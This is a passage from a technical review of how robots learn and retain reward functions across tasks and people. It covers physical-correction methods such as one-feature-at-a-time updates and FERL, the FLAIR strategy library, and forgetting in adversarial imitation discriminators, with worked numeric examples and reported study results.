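A later experiment with simulated robot arms suggests when a shared reward is worth keeping. In *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) used the same division as Amin and colleagues, with a known reward for each task and an unknown "common-sense" reward shared by all tasks. In one case, the common-sense reward was for moving the arm at a certain velocity. The researchers learned it from demonstrations of a single task, using a discriminator that separates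 the expert's behaviour from the robot's. The robot trained during this process moved at the right velocity, but a new robot trained from scratch on the finished reward did not, even on the same task with the same target. Every robot completed its main task in every trial, so the success rate did not reveal the failure.

Glazer and colleagues then gradually widened the range of training tasks. With rewards learned on one type of task, such as closing a drawer, new robots reached 82% to 93% of the target velocity on that type, but only 20% to 50% on four other types. Training on several types together produced a reward that transferred. A component learned from a narrow set of tasks may therefore be wrong for a new task before any forgetting occurs, a particular concern for a lifelong learner in its first few tasks. Glazer and colleagues had all their tasks from the start and could mix them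 throughout training. *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2022), which cites ELIRL, returns to the harder case in which demonstrations arrive in sequence.

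## Physical corrections: changing one preference without disturbing the others

Someone who sees a robot arm carrying a mug too high can push the arm down instead of demonstrating the whole task again. Under the most common control methods, the arm gives way and then returns to its planned path, so the person has to push it again next time. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues argued in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017) that a push contains information about how the robot should do its task, and that the robot should learn from it.

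Corrections raise the problem of forgetting on a small scale. If the robot already holds the mug level, it should still do so after a person teaches it to carry the mug lower. But changing only one thing by pushing an arm with seven joints is hard, and a push meant to lower the mug often tilts it as well.

### From a push to a reward update

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, describe the method in full. The reward is linear, with every feature scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the person knows the right weights but the robot does not. Ideally, the robot would keep a probability distribution over all possible weights and plan under that uncertainty. That takes too long while the arm is moving, so the robot keeps a single best estimate and repeats five steps:

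1. Plan the trajectory with the highest reward under the current weights, and follow it with a controller that acts like a damped spring, so that the arm yields to a push.
2. When someone pushes, bend the planned trajectory in the direction of the push. The two ends stay in place, and the points around the push move with it. The bent trajectory is the robot's guess at what the person wants.
3. Add up each feature along both trajectories, and subtract the planned total from the corrected one.
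4. Multiply these differences by a step size, α, and add them to the weights.
5. Plan again with the new weights.

If Φ stands for the feature totals, the update is:

new weights = old weights + α × (Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned))

Losey and colleagues derive this rule from two assumptions. The first is that the probability that the person intends a given trajectory grows exponentially with its reward minus a penalty for straying far from the robot's plan. The second is that the true weights probably lie near the robot's starting weights. The step size α is the variance assumed around those starting weights, so a large α means that the robot treats them as a weak guide to the true ones.

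The update has the same direction as a gradient step on the Bradley-Terry model, but it doesn't shrink when the reward already matches the person's preference. The weights equal the starting weights plus α times the sum of the differences so far, so the contribution of an old correction never shrinks, though a later correction can cancel it.

In an invented example, the two features are the mug's height above the table and its tilt, both averaged over the trajectory to keep the numbers small. The robot starts with a weight of 0 on height and −0.5 on tilt, so tilting the mug lowers the reward but its height has no effect. The person pushes the arm down, which reduces the height from 0.8 to 0.5, but the push also twists the wrist and raises the tilt from 0.1 to 0.3. The differences are −0.3 and +0.2, and the step size is 1.

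| | Weight on height | Weight on tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Before the push | 0 | −0.5 |
| After updating both weights | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| After updating only height | −0.3 | −0.5 |

The person wanted the first change, but updating both weights also cuts the penalty on tilt by two-fifths. Suppose the robot must choose between a path at height 0.5 with the mug level and a path at height 0.2 with a tilt of 0.25. If it updated both weights, the level path scores −0.15 and the tilted one −0.135, so it tilts the mug. If it updated only the height weight, the tilted path scores −0.185 and the robot keeps the mug level.

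An early test of the method avoided this problem by giving the robot only one weight to learn. Ten participants corrected an arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. When the arm learned from their pushes, they used less force and spent less time correcting it than when it yielded and then returned to its plan. They rated its understanding of their wishes at 5.1 on a seven-point scale when it learned, compared with 1.7 when it didn't, but they did not find it more predictable.

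### Updating one feature at a time

*Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (2018), by the same group, proposes that the robot assume each push is an attempt to change a single feature. According to the abstract, reprinted in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), people who taught the robot this way did better, especially when several features needed changing. Losey and colleagues describe the rule and a user study in detail in an article that incorporates parts of this work.

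To find the intended feature, the robot could compute how changing each weight in turn would alter its planned trajectory, then pick the weight whose effect best matches the push. This takes too long during a push, so the researchers assume that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature. The robot then updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. A different push a moment later can still update a different weight.

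In the example, height changed by 0.3 and tilt by 0.2, so the robot updates the weight on height and leaves the weight on tilt alone. If the push had instead lowered the mug by 0.2 and tilted it by 0.3, the robot would have updated only tilt, weakening a preference that was already right and learning nothing about height. The all-at-once rule would have learned something about both. One-at-a-time learning therefore depends on the intended change being larger than the accidental one.

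In a simulation, learning one preference at a time helped when the person's errors were moderate. The simulated person wanted a cup carried closer to the table and had no preference about its distance from her body, but her noisy pushes tended to pull it towards her. The all-at-once robot learned that this distance mattered, and she had to undo the mistake. She corrected that robot during an average of 5.24 time steps, compared with 3.56 for the one-at-a-time robot. When her pushes were exact, the two rules gave the same result.

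Twelve people then tried both rules on a real seven-jointed arm that carried a cup to a table. In one task, only the weight on height was wrong. In the other, the weights on height and cup angle were both wrong. The researchers set the correct weights themselves and showed each participant the path that the robot should follow. They also explained how each rule worked, but gave no advice on how to push. Their analysis compared the learned weights with the correct ones, as well as the trajectories that those weights would produce:

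| Result at the end of the task | Only height wrong | Height and angle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between learned and correct weights | No significant difference | Better one at a time |
| Error in cup angle | Smaller one at a time | Smaller one at a time |
| Error in height | Smaller all at once | Smaller one at a time |

The task with one wrong weight comes closest to testing forgetting, because the robot started with the right weight on cup angle and only had to keep it. One-at-a-time learning preserved that weight better, but the robot learned the new height preference less well, a common trade-off in continual learning. When two weights were wrong, learning one at a time helped with both.

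In both tasks, one-at-a-time learning led to fewer updates in the wrong direction. Participants also reported less need to undo mistakes, on a set of questions that included whether they had to re-teach something the robot had known at the start. However, the two rules did not differ significantly in overall success ratings, in the force or time people spent, or in the average quality of the path the arm actually followed. People were correcting the arm throughout, which may have hidden the damage to the reward. Those corrections would be missing if the robot carried the same weights into its next task with nobody there to push it.

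The study was small, and eleven of the twelve participants had technical backgrounds. They had only two weights to correct, so the results provide little evidence about a reward with dozens of features, some of which a person might not recognise. Losey and colleagues add that preferences about timing would need a different way of inferring the intended trajectory.

Both rules also treat successive pushes as independent evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) challenges this assumption because people often need several connected corrections to fix a robot's behaviour. Someone might lower the arm with one push and straighten the cup with the next. A robot that learns from the first push alone may mistake an unfinished correction for a preference.

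### Adding a feature the robot lacks

One-at-a-time learning protects old weights only if the robot has a feature for what the person wants. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations* (2023) gives the example of a person who pushes an arm sideways to keep a cup of coffee away from a laptop. If the robot has no feature for distance to objects, or has one that doesn't work in this room, it will use some other feature to explain the push and change a weight that had nothing to do with the correction.

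Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) had already studied robots in this position in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*. They pointed out that a robot may be uncertain about which of its possible rewards is correct without allowing for the possibility that all of them are wrong. A robot could detect that they were all wrong, but then it could only ignore the push or stop the task. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) added a third option, Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), in which the robot asks the person to teach it the missing feature.

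FERL detects a missing feature by checking how efficient the push was. The robot works out how the push changed its known features, then computes the smallest push that would have had the same effect on them. Its confidence is inversely proportional to the difference between the squared sizes of the two pushes:

confidence ∝ 1 / (‖actual push‖² − ‖most efficient push‖²)

Suppose the person pushes with a force of 10 units. If she is lowering the mug and the most efficient push would take 9 units, the difference between the squared forces is 100 − 81 = 19. If she is moving the mug sideways around the laptop, its height and tilt hardly change, and a push of 1 unit would have had the same effect on them. The difference is then 99, and the robot's confidence is about five times lower. If its confidence falls below a set threshold, the robot asks for a new feature. A very clumsy push to correct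 a known feature is also inefficient, so the robot may sometimes ask when no feature is missing.

To teach the feature, the person records several *feature traces*. For the laptop, she starts each trace with the arm directly above it and moves the arm outwards until she is comfortable with the distance. She doesn't usually have to give any numbers, because the robot assumes that the feature's value falls steadily from its highest level at the start of the trace to its lowest at the end. If a trace starts or ends at a level in between, she can give that level as a percentage.

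A small neural network learns the feature from pairs of states, using the same logistic formula as the Bradley-Terry model but comparing feature values instead of rewards. In each pair, the state that comes earlier in the trace should have the higher value. A trace of 31 states, the average length in the experiments, contains 465 such pairs. A second loss term encourages all traces to start at the same high value and end at the same low one.

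The robot then adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero and goes back to the push it could not explain. Following the one-at-a-time rule, it updates only the weight of the feature that changed most, which is now the new one, so the old features and their weights stay the same.

This is a form of parameter isolation. When the robot adds the feature, the reward of every trajectory stays the same because the new term is zero. Even after the new weight has grown, the old reward still holds wherever the new feature is zero, such as in a room without a laptop. This depends on the network having learned the feature correctly. If it gives positive values to places far from any laptop, the robot will start avoiding them, and its old behaviour will change even though its old weights have not. The next push may also change any of the old weights.

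### How well people can teach features

Bobu and colleagues first taught six features to a real arm and compared each with the true feature at 10,000 positions, many of them far from the traces. Distance to the table and distance to a laptop needed only four traces each. A more complicated feature, which penalised passing over or between two objects, needed more, and the network still captured only its general shape, partly because of accidental correlations in the input. The network had trouble learning from positions and orientations together, so the researchers trained each feature on one or the other.

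Twelve users then taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces for each. Their features were far more accurate than untrained networks, and the difference from features taught by experts was not statistically significant (p = 0.096). But all the users had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach, whereas a person at home would first have to work out what the robot was missing.

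To test the effect on the reward, the researchers gave the real arm two known features and left out a third. The correct reward gave one known feature and the missing one a weight of 10 each. The other known feature, cup angle, had a weight of 0, to check whether the robot would learn to ignore it. The researchers compared FERL with a neural network that also received the known features but was trained on full demonstrations by maximum entropy IRL. FERL's reward was closer to the correct one at every amount of data, although its traces averaged half as many states as the demonstrations. When the robot used the rewards to plan trajectories, without policies, for 100 pairs of start and goal positions, the trajectories planned with FERL's reward scored better under the correct reward.

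FERL kept its advantage when the non-expert users taught the missing feature. These tests measured the reward as a whole, so damage to a known preference would have increased the error. But they did not separate such damage from mistakes in the new feature, or compare the known preference before and after the teaching.

### A reward model without pre-programmed features

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) avoids the missing-feature problem by starting without a list of features. Its reward model is a set of neural networks that score the robot's state directly, using inputs such as the positions of its joints and nearby objects. The robot makes slightly altered versions of each trajectory a person provides and trains the networks to score the person's version higher. Demonstrations, corrections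 and rankings can all train the same model, in any order. An optimiser then turns the reward into a trajectory, without the trial and error of reinforcement learning.

In simulations and a user study, this method learned tasks more accurately than the methods it was compared with, especially tasks the robot's designers had not anticipated. Participants also preferred working with it. Better learning of new tasks does not imply that the robot keeps what it already knew.

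The design has a disadvantage here compared with FERL. In FERL, the preference for a level cup has its own weight, which the robot can leave unchanged. In a neural reward model, the same parameters may contribute to every preference, so a correction about height can change how the model scores tilt. Replaying old corrections alongside each new one could protect against this. Mehta and Losey also allow the designer to add known features to the network's input, which may help it learn but does not give each preference its own weight.

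With FERL, the robot detects that a feature is missing, but a person has to identify it and spend time teaching it, whereas a neural model has to work out the relevant features from its ordinary training data. In Bobu and colleagues' experiments, the neural network trained on demonstrations often failed to find a good balance between several features, even with more data than FERL. That network was not Mehta and Losey's model, however, so the result does not show whether FERL or their model would do better.

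### Learning from the moments before a push

All these methods compare the corrected motion with the motion it replaced. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) also uses what the robot was doing before the person stepped in. Each correction becomes a set of comparisons between pieces of behaviour. The robot uses these comparisons to learn a value function, a neural network that estimates how good the person considers a state or trajectory.

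For the motion after the intervention, the corrected path should have a higher value than the path the robot had planned. This assumes only that the correction was better, not that it was ideal. For the motion before the intervention, Wang and Fitzgerald test whether the value falls steadily until the person intervenes, or rises to a peak and then falls, as when a robot makes good progress before going wrong. Nobody can observe the peak directly, so the algorithm alternates between estimating its position and retraining the value function.

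This extra evidence could reduce accidental learning, because a clumsy push doesn't affect the motion that came before it. If the mug was rising but level until the person intervened, the earlier states suggest that height was the problem and give no evidence against keeping the mug level. But the robot was probably also getting closer to its goal, and if it assumed that value always falls before a correction, it would treat that progress as a fault too. The peak hypothesis makes this mistake less likely.

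The timing of corrections is useful only if people intervene for consistent reasons. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists three assumptions behind earlier work on corrections: people intervene only when the robot is clearly departing from the objective, can accurately predict whether a correction is necessary, and balance precision against physical effort. The 2026 paper notes that people's decisions to intervene don't always match whether the robot is succeeding or failing.

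Wang and Fitzgerald evaluated the method on 876 corrections from 120 people. Since nobody can measure a person's true values directly, they tested how well the learned values identified the person's intended goal and predicted corrections. Comparisons from after the intervention were particularly useful for identifying the goal, and those from before it were good for predicting corrections. Combining the two worked well on both tests, including for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

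The combined method trains separate value functions for the two sources and merges their scores only when it makes a prediction. Training on one source therefore cannot overwrite what the robot learned from the other. But each value function still combines many preferences, and the separation does not stop a later correction from disturbing an earlier one within the same function.

### From one session to a sequence of tasks

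Losey and colleagues tested interference between preferences within short teaching sessions. They started the robot with a deliberately incorrect reward for each task and did not retest it on earlier tasks. A test across tasks would have to carry the learned weights from one task to the next, then return to the earlier task to check both the old reward and the behaviour it produces.

Bobu and colleagues came closer in a separate experiment, where the robot started with no features and the person taught it up to three, one after another. The person taught a sequence of features rather than tasks, and the robot learned the weights only at the end, from demonstrations. Since each feature had its own network, teaching the third could not damage the first. When experts taught the features, the final reward was usually more accurate than that of the neural network trained on demonstrations alone,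 but there was no reliable advantage when the non-expert users taught them. Keeping the features separate also preserved the errors in each one, and the reward combined those errors.

Protection against accidental changes also doesn't resolve genuine conflicts between tasks. Suppose a person teaches the robot to carry mugs low and, the next day, pushes the arm up because it is about to carry a pan through a row of glasses. The push changes only height, so the one-at-a-time rule will weaken the weight that keeps the mug low, much as the ringing phone reversed the preference about speed in the earlier example. FERL's confidence test won't prevent this either. Height explains the push well, so the robot has no reason to ask for a feature that would distinguish the pan from the mug.

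## A growing library of strategies learned from successive demonstrators

A robot that learned to carry mugs low and pans high could keep both lessons by storing them as separate entries in a library. *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* describes FLAIR, a method that builds such a library. However, FLAIR mainly learns from a sequence of people who show different ways to do the same task, whereas Mendez and colleagues designed ELIRL for a sequence of different tasks.

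In the paper's running example, people take turns teaching a robot arm to return a table tennis ball. The first shows a topspin stroke and the second a slice. The third shows a push, which the robot can reproduce by blending topspin and slice, so the push adds nothing to the library. The robot might forget the topspin stroke after learning from many more people, or it might forget what makes any return good.

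### A task reward and a strategy reward

FLAIR takes its division of the reward from Multi-Strategy Reward Distillation (MSRD), which Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, developed for demonstrators who share a goal but differ in style. The reward for strategy i is:

R(i) = R(task) + α × R(strategy i)

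All strategies share one neural network, R(task). Each strategy also has its own network for the second part of the reward, which is weighted by α. In table tennis, R(task) should reward returning the ball over the net, and the topspin network should reward the quick upward motion that produces topspin.

The sum alone would allow a strategy network to learn the whole reward and leave R(task) empty, so MSRD penalises large outputs from the strategy networks. Storing what the demonstrators have in common once in R(task) reduces this penalty, and the strategy networks therefore tend to keep only what is peculiar to each style.

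An older approach sorts the demonstrations into groups and fits a separate reward to each group. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) extends one such method to continuous states. But each reward is fitted to only part of the data, and the usual grouping methods need all the demonstrations in advance. Chen and colleagues found that sharing the task part of the reward across strategies, as MSRD does, made that part more accurate. With demonstrations of 20 strategies on an inverted pendulum, where a cart moves to keep a pole upright, MSRD's task reward had a correlation of 0.998 with the true one, compared with 0.51 for a single reward fitted to all the demonstrations. On a hopping robot with two strategies, the correlations were 0.943 and 0.89.

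MSRD needs a label that gives the strategy behind each demonstration, and it trains on all of them at once. FLAIR removes both requirements.

### How FLAIR handles a new demonstration

Each stored strategy has a policy as well as a reward network. When a demonstration arrives, FLAIR goes through these steps:

1. Build mixtures of the stored policies. A mixture takes a weighted average of the actions that the policies choose, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. FLAIR draws the weights at random and runs each mixture in the environment.
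2. Compare the states each mixture visits with those in the demonstration, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. If a mixture's divergence is below a threshold, store its weights for this demonstrator and skip to step 5.
3. If no mixture passes, train a new policy and a new strategy reward on this demonstration alone. FLAIR does this with adversarial IRL (AIRL), which learns a reward by training a network to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the robot's.
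4. Compare the new policy with the best mixture and keep whichever is closer to the demonstration. If the new policy wins, add it and its reward to the library, and record the demonstration as the strategy's "pure" example.
5. Train the task reward, the strategy rewards and the policies together.

FLAIR therefore uses the threshold to determine when to consider a new strategy and the comparison in step 4 to determine whether to add it. The researchers tuned the threshold by hand for each simulated task: 1.0 for the inverted pendulum, 40 for a lunar lander and 8 for a two-legged walker. A lower threshold matches each person more closely but requires a larger library and more training.

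The paper's supplement lists the best divergences for eight demonstrations in one pendulum trial. Random search got four below 1.0 (some estimates were negative, which can happen with limited data). Another stayed near 19 with every search method the researchers tried, so no blend of the stored policies came close to it. On the eighth demonstration, random search stopped at 2.52, while particle swarm optimisation found a mixture at −1.35. A poor search can therefore make a familiar style look new and trigger unnecessary training. On average, the two methods did about equally well.

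Step 5 includes a loss called between-class discrimination, which uses the mixture weights to train the strategy rewards. If a person's stroke is 30% topspin, its probability under the topspin reward should be 30% of the pure topspin demonstration's probability. In maximum entropy IRL, probability grows exponentially with reward, so the mixed stroke's total reward should be about 1.2 lower than the pure demonstration's (the natural logarithm of 0.3 is about −1.2). A demonstration with no topspin should receive as low a topspin reward as possible.

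In the pendulum task, this loss improved the average return from −129.6 to −38.5 and made the strategy rewards much better at distinguishing styles. The task reward's accuracy barely changed, with a correlation of 0.954 without the loss and 0.953 when it was added.

### What stays fixed and what can drift

FLAIR keeps training its old networks as its library grows, whereas parameter isolation would freeze them. Once it has three strategies, it runs step 5 after every demonstration, including those that a mixture already explains. This step updates the shared task reward and the reward and policy of every existing strategy. *Strategy Discovery and Mixture in Lifelong Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration* (Jayanthi, Chen and Gombolay, 2022) describes FLAIR's forerunner, DMSRD, which also updates all of these when it adds a strategy.

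Only the past demonstrations, the choice of pure example for each strategy, and the mixture weights for each earlier demonstrator stay the same. The behaviour can still change even though the weights are fixed. For example, if the third person's push is half topspin and half slice, any change to the topspin policy also changes the push.

Old rewards can also drift because they include the shared task reward, which later demonstrators can change. In an invented example with α = 1, one resident likes her robot to pass slowly. The task reward is 1.0 for a slow pass and 1.2 for a fast one, and her strategy reward adds 0.6 to the slow pass, so the slow pass scores higher, 1.6 to 1.2. Several people who prefer speed then teach the robot, and the task reward for a fast pass rises to 1.8. The fast pass now scores higher, 1.8 to 1.6, even though her strategy reward hasn't changed.

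FLAIR protects against this mainly through replay. The joint training uses the pure demonstrations of every strategy, so her slow pass would still be in the training data and would push the combined reward back towards her preference. Replay makes severe forgetting less likely but does not rule it out. The researchers name catastrophic forgetting as a limitation of FLAIR and attribute it to AIRL, whose learned reward keeps changing as the robot's behaviour changes.

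### Three simulated tasks

The main experiments used ten demonstrations for each of three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, landing a spacecraft and making a walker move forward. The demonstrators were policies rather than people. The researchers trained them to do the task while behaving differently from one another, which produced, for example, walkers that limped, ran or hopped.

The researchers compared FLAIR with AIRL, trained separately on each demonstration, and with MSRD, which received the true strategy labels. They gave all three methods the same number of episodes (complete runs of the task) and ran each method three times. The table shows the average return on the true task reward, where higher is better, and the average final size of FLAIR's library.

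| Task | AIRL | MSRD | FLAIR | Strategies in FLAIR's library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | −172.7 | −166.4 | −38.5 | 6.3 |
| Lunar lander | −7,418.1 | −9,895.3 | −6,346.6 | 5.3 |
| Bipedal walker | −30,637.2 | −74,166.0 | −7,064.0 | 3.3 |

The returns are large negative numbers partly because the researchers stopped episodes from ending early, so a failing robot kept collecting penalties. FLAIR had the best return in all three tasks, though its advantage over AIRL on the lander was not statistically significant.

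FLAIR's advantage over AIRL was less clear for style than for task performance. Its divergence from the demonstrations was slightly lower than AIRL's in every task, but the difference was significant only for the lander. FLAIR also scored higher than AIRL on the true style rewards, but not significantly in any task. Training a separate model for each person is a strong alternative if the aim is to copy that person, and because the models share no parameters, learning from a later person can't change an earlier person's model.

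The main argument for the library is that it makes learning faster. FLAIR's search for a mixture needed 77% fewer episodes than AIRL, and 79% fewer than MSRD, to model a demonstration equally well. These figures probably understate the advantage, because they leave out three of AIRL's ten policies and four of MSRD's that had not matched FLAIR's after 10,000 episodes. But they count only FLAIR's search, not its other training. In the pendulum task, each demonstration also triggered 400 iterations of joint training once the library had three strategies, and a failed search led to another 600 iterations to train a new policy.

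### A hundred demonstrations

To test how the library grows, the researchers used 100 demonstrations, from five policies and 95 random mixtures of them. FLAIR learned from these in sequence and ended with 17 strategies for the pendulum, 10 for the lander and 6 for the walker. The library grew much more slowly than the number of demonstrations.

This test suits the method unusually well, because 95 of the demonstrations were constructed as blends and five strategies could in principle have covered every demonstration. The pendulum library still held more than three times that many. In the earlier pendulum experiment, where the researchers deliberately made the ten demonstrations different, FLAIR needed about six strategies. How fast a library would grow in a real household depends on how often people's habits are blends of one another, which neither experiment measured.

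The same experiment gives the best evidence about forgetting. FLAIR's returns stayed high throughout, and their average matched or exceeded its performance with ten demonstrations. But the correlation between the learned and true task rewards fell slightly, and FLAIR matched the demonstrators' behaviour slightly less closely. The researchers attribute both declines to forgetting. Returns alone would not have shown the problem, much as success rates did not show lost preferences in the work of Hong and colleagues.

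Jayanthi and colleagues had been more optimistic about DMSRD. After 100 demonstrations, its task reward correlated with the true reward at 0.889, which they took as a sign that the method could mitigate forgetting. Tracking the correlation throughout the sequence, as in the FLAIR experiment, is a better test of forgetting than a single final score.

Even that test covers only the shared part of the reward. The researchers did not report each strategy's reward or policy both just after FLAIR learned it and after later demonstrations, so backward transfer for individual strategies is unknown. They did check the strategy rewards at the end of the ten-demonstration experiment. In the pendulum task, each reward still distinguished its own pure demonstration from the others, even for strategies learned early in the sequence. This suggests that the rewards still represented distinct styles, but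 the demonstrations were also training data, and the researchers did not use the old rewards to train new policies.

### Twenty-eight people and a table tennis robot

The table tennis study tested whether mixtures could satisfy real people. One participant guided a seven-jointed robot arm through four strokes (push, slice, topspin and lob), and the researchers trained a policy for each. Twenty-eight college students then practised the same strokes, and each demonstrated the one they preferred.

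Trying hundreds of mixtures on a physical arm would have taken too long, so the researchers created 20 and used the same set for everyone. For each student, they picked the mixtures closest to and furthest from the demonstration, and also trained a new policy from scratch with a budget of 20 episodes. The students returned to watch four strikes from each of the three, in random order, and rated every strike on how well it did the task and how well it matched their style.

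| Policy | Task score (16 to 80) | Style score (24 to 120) |
|---|---|---|
| Closest mixture | 66.9 | 96.6 |
| Furthest mixture | 59.5 | 70.3 |
| Trained from scratch | 56.6 | 90.0 |

The closest mixture scored significantly higher than both alternatives on both measures. The large gap in style between the closest and furthest mixtures suggests that the divergence measure reflects differences people notice. The gap between the closest mixture and the policy trained from scratch is smaller and might close with more practice, since 20 episodes is very little. Several students described the from-scratch policies as jerky or noisy.

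The study provides little evidence about rewards and none about forgetting. The researchers trained the four strokes by direct imitation, without a learned reward. They tried AIRL on each student's demonstrations, but it could not produce a usable policy on the real arm in 20 episodes. They trained all four strokes before the students arrived and added none afterwards, so later training could not have damaged an earlier stroke. Chen and colleagues came closer to testing learned rewards on a real arm in the earlier MSRD work. There, the robot learned three strokes from ten people's demonstrations and hit 83% of the balls fed to it, but it learned the strokes together.

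### The costs of a library

Each new strategy adds a reward network and a policy network, and FLAIR also keeps every demonstration and its mixture weights. All this takes little storage in simulation, but a robot that learns from camera images would need much larger networks. Computation also grows with the library, because joint training covers every strategy and random search has more mixture weights to optimize.

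To choose an entry for a new person, FLAIR needs a demonstration and many trial runs, up to 2,000 in the pendulum task. It has to run the mixtures because averaging two good actions can produce a bad one. If one policy passes to the left of a chair and another to the right, the average may drive the robot straight into it. The divergence test should reject that mixture, but only after a trial run, and outside a simulator the robot would hit the chair during that run.

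A library also makes it harder to replace a preference. If the resident who liked slow passes now demonstrates a fast one, FLAIR treats this as another demonstration to explain and keeps the old strategy. It has no rule for deciding that the new preference replaces the old one. *Efficient Sensorimotor Learning for Open-world Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes a related problem, "skill unlearning", which is how to make a lifelong learner drop dangerous or unwanted behaviour. According to the thesis, ensuring that a neural policy doesn't return to such behaviour as it continues to learn is an open challenge.

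Finally, FLAIR may not use a later demonstration to improve how it models an earlier one. Suppose it approximates one person's push as a blend of topspin and slice, and a later player demonstrates a much better push, which FLAIR adds as a new strategy. The earlier player keeps her old weights, which don't include the new strategy. The shared task reward may improve for her, but she won't get the better push unless the robot searches for her weights again. The researchers suggest changing FLAIR in the future so that new strategies can model earlier demonstrations. They also suggest starting with a varied set of demonstrations, because a narrow early set can bias the task reward and leave the library with too few distinct styles to blend.

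## Rewards learned by a discriminator: forgetting within a single task

FLAIR's developers attributed its forgetting to adversarial IRL, the method it uses to learn rewards. This kind of forgetting can happen within a single task, because an adversarial method trains its reward on the robot's behaviour as the robot improves. The reward can therefore lose what it learned about the robot's early mistakes.

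Adversarial imitation learning trains a policy together with a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability D that a state and action came from the expert's demonstrations and not from the robot. The original version, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), repeats three steps:

1. Run the robot's current policy and record what it does.
2. Train the discriminator to give the expert's behaviour a high D and the robot's a low one.
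3. Train the policy by reinforcement learning, with a reward computed from D.

A common form of that reward is:

r(s, a) = −log(1 − D(s, a))

The reward −log(1 − D) is 0.11 when D is 0.1, 0.69 when D is 0.5, and 4.61 when D is 0.99. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) notes that this steep rise near 1 can make training unstable. Adversarial IRL instead uses log D − log(1 − D), which is negative when D is below 0.5. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) compared such choices by training more than 500,000 agents. The adversarial IRL reward worked best with demonstrations generated by another algorithm, while −log(1 − D) worked best with human demonstrations.

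Ideally, training ends when the discriminator can no longer tell the robot from the expert. D is then 0.5 wherever the robot goes, and every action earns 0.69. A constant reward can't teach a new robot anything, even though the trained robot may behave perfectly. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) points out that the discriminator's output is arbitrary in the parts of the environment that neither the expert nor the trained robot visits. A new robot starts by moving at random, so it will spend much of its time in those parts.

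### A classifier with a changing opponent

Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, argue that the discriminator faces a continual learning problem because it is trained at each iteration to distinguish the latest policy from the expert. The robot's clumsy early behaviour soon disappears from the training data, and the discriminator may gradually lose the ability to recognise it. The final discriminator gives useful rewards to policies similar to the last few it was trained on, but may mislead a policy that starts from scratch.

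In a hypothetical example, a robot learns to carry a hot drink past a seated person. At first it lurches across the room, and the discriminator learns that the expert doesn't move this way. Later the robot moves smoothly but passes slightly too close to the person, so the discriminator comes to rely on distance alone. It then scores a lurching run that stays far from the person as more expert-like than a smooth run that passes slightly too close.

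| | Lurching run: D | Lurching run: reward | Smooth pass: D | Smooth pass: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early discriminator | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Final discriminator | 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Average of the two rewards | | 0.63 | | 0.80 |

Luo and colleagues looked for this effect in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They trained a policy with GAIL and saved the discriminator every five iterations. They also trained another policy on the true reward and recorded its behaviour at every stage of training, from poor to good. Then they scored all the recorded behaviour with each saved discriminator.

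The early discriminators were better at recognising that poor behaviour was not the expert's. The final ones could no longer do this and gave poor behaviour a higher reward than good behaviour, though they were more accurate on good behaviour. The comparison is direct evidence of forgetting in a reward because it uses the same data before and after the later training, but it covers only one environment.

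### Averaging the saved discriminators

The proposed remedy is Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator-Ensemble Reward Learning (DARL). It follows GAIL but keeps old discriminators:

1. Train the policy on the reward from the current discriminator.
2. Train the discriminator on the demonstrations and the robot's behaviour.
3. Every five iterations, save a frozen copy of the discriminator.
4. When training ends, compute −log(1 − D) with every saved copy and use the average as the reward.

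This works like parameter isolation, since later training can't change a saved copy. In the invented example, the average of the two rewards again favours the smooth pass. But −log(1 − D) has no upper limit, so one confident mistake can outweigh a correct score. If the final discriminator gave the lurching run a D of 0.99, the average reward for lurching would be 2.33, compared with 0.80 for the smooth pass. A large ensemble reduces this risk. Luo and colleagues trained for 500 iterations, which gives 100 saved copies, all of which must score every action when a new robot trains on the reward. They leave other ways of combining the copies to future work.

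### Dependence on the environment's dynamics

DARL also addresses a problem unrelated to forgetting. Potential-based shaping, one reason why many rewards can explain the same demonstrations, assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state and pays the robot for moving to a state with a higher potential. If T(s, a) is the state that follows action a in state s, the shaped reward is:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s)

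The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, reduces the value of later rewards. Over a whole trajectory, the added terms cancel except at the ends, so shaping doesn't change which policy is best. But T describes the environment in which the robot learned the reward. If the floor becomes slippery or the arm carries a heavier load, the same action leads to a different state, so the terms no longer cancel and the reward may favour the wrong behaviour.

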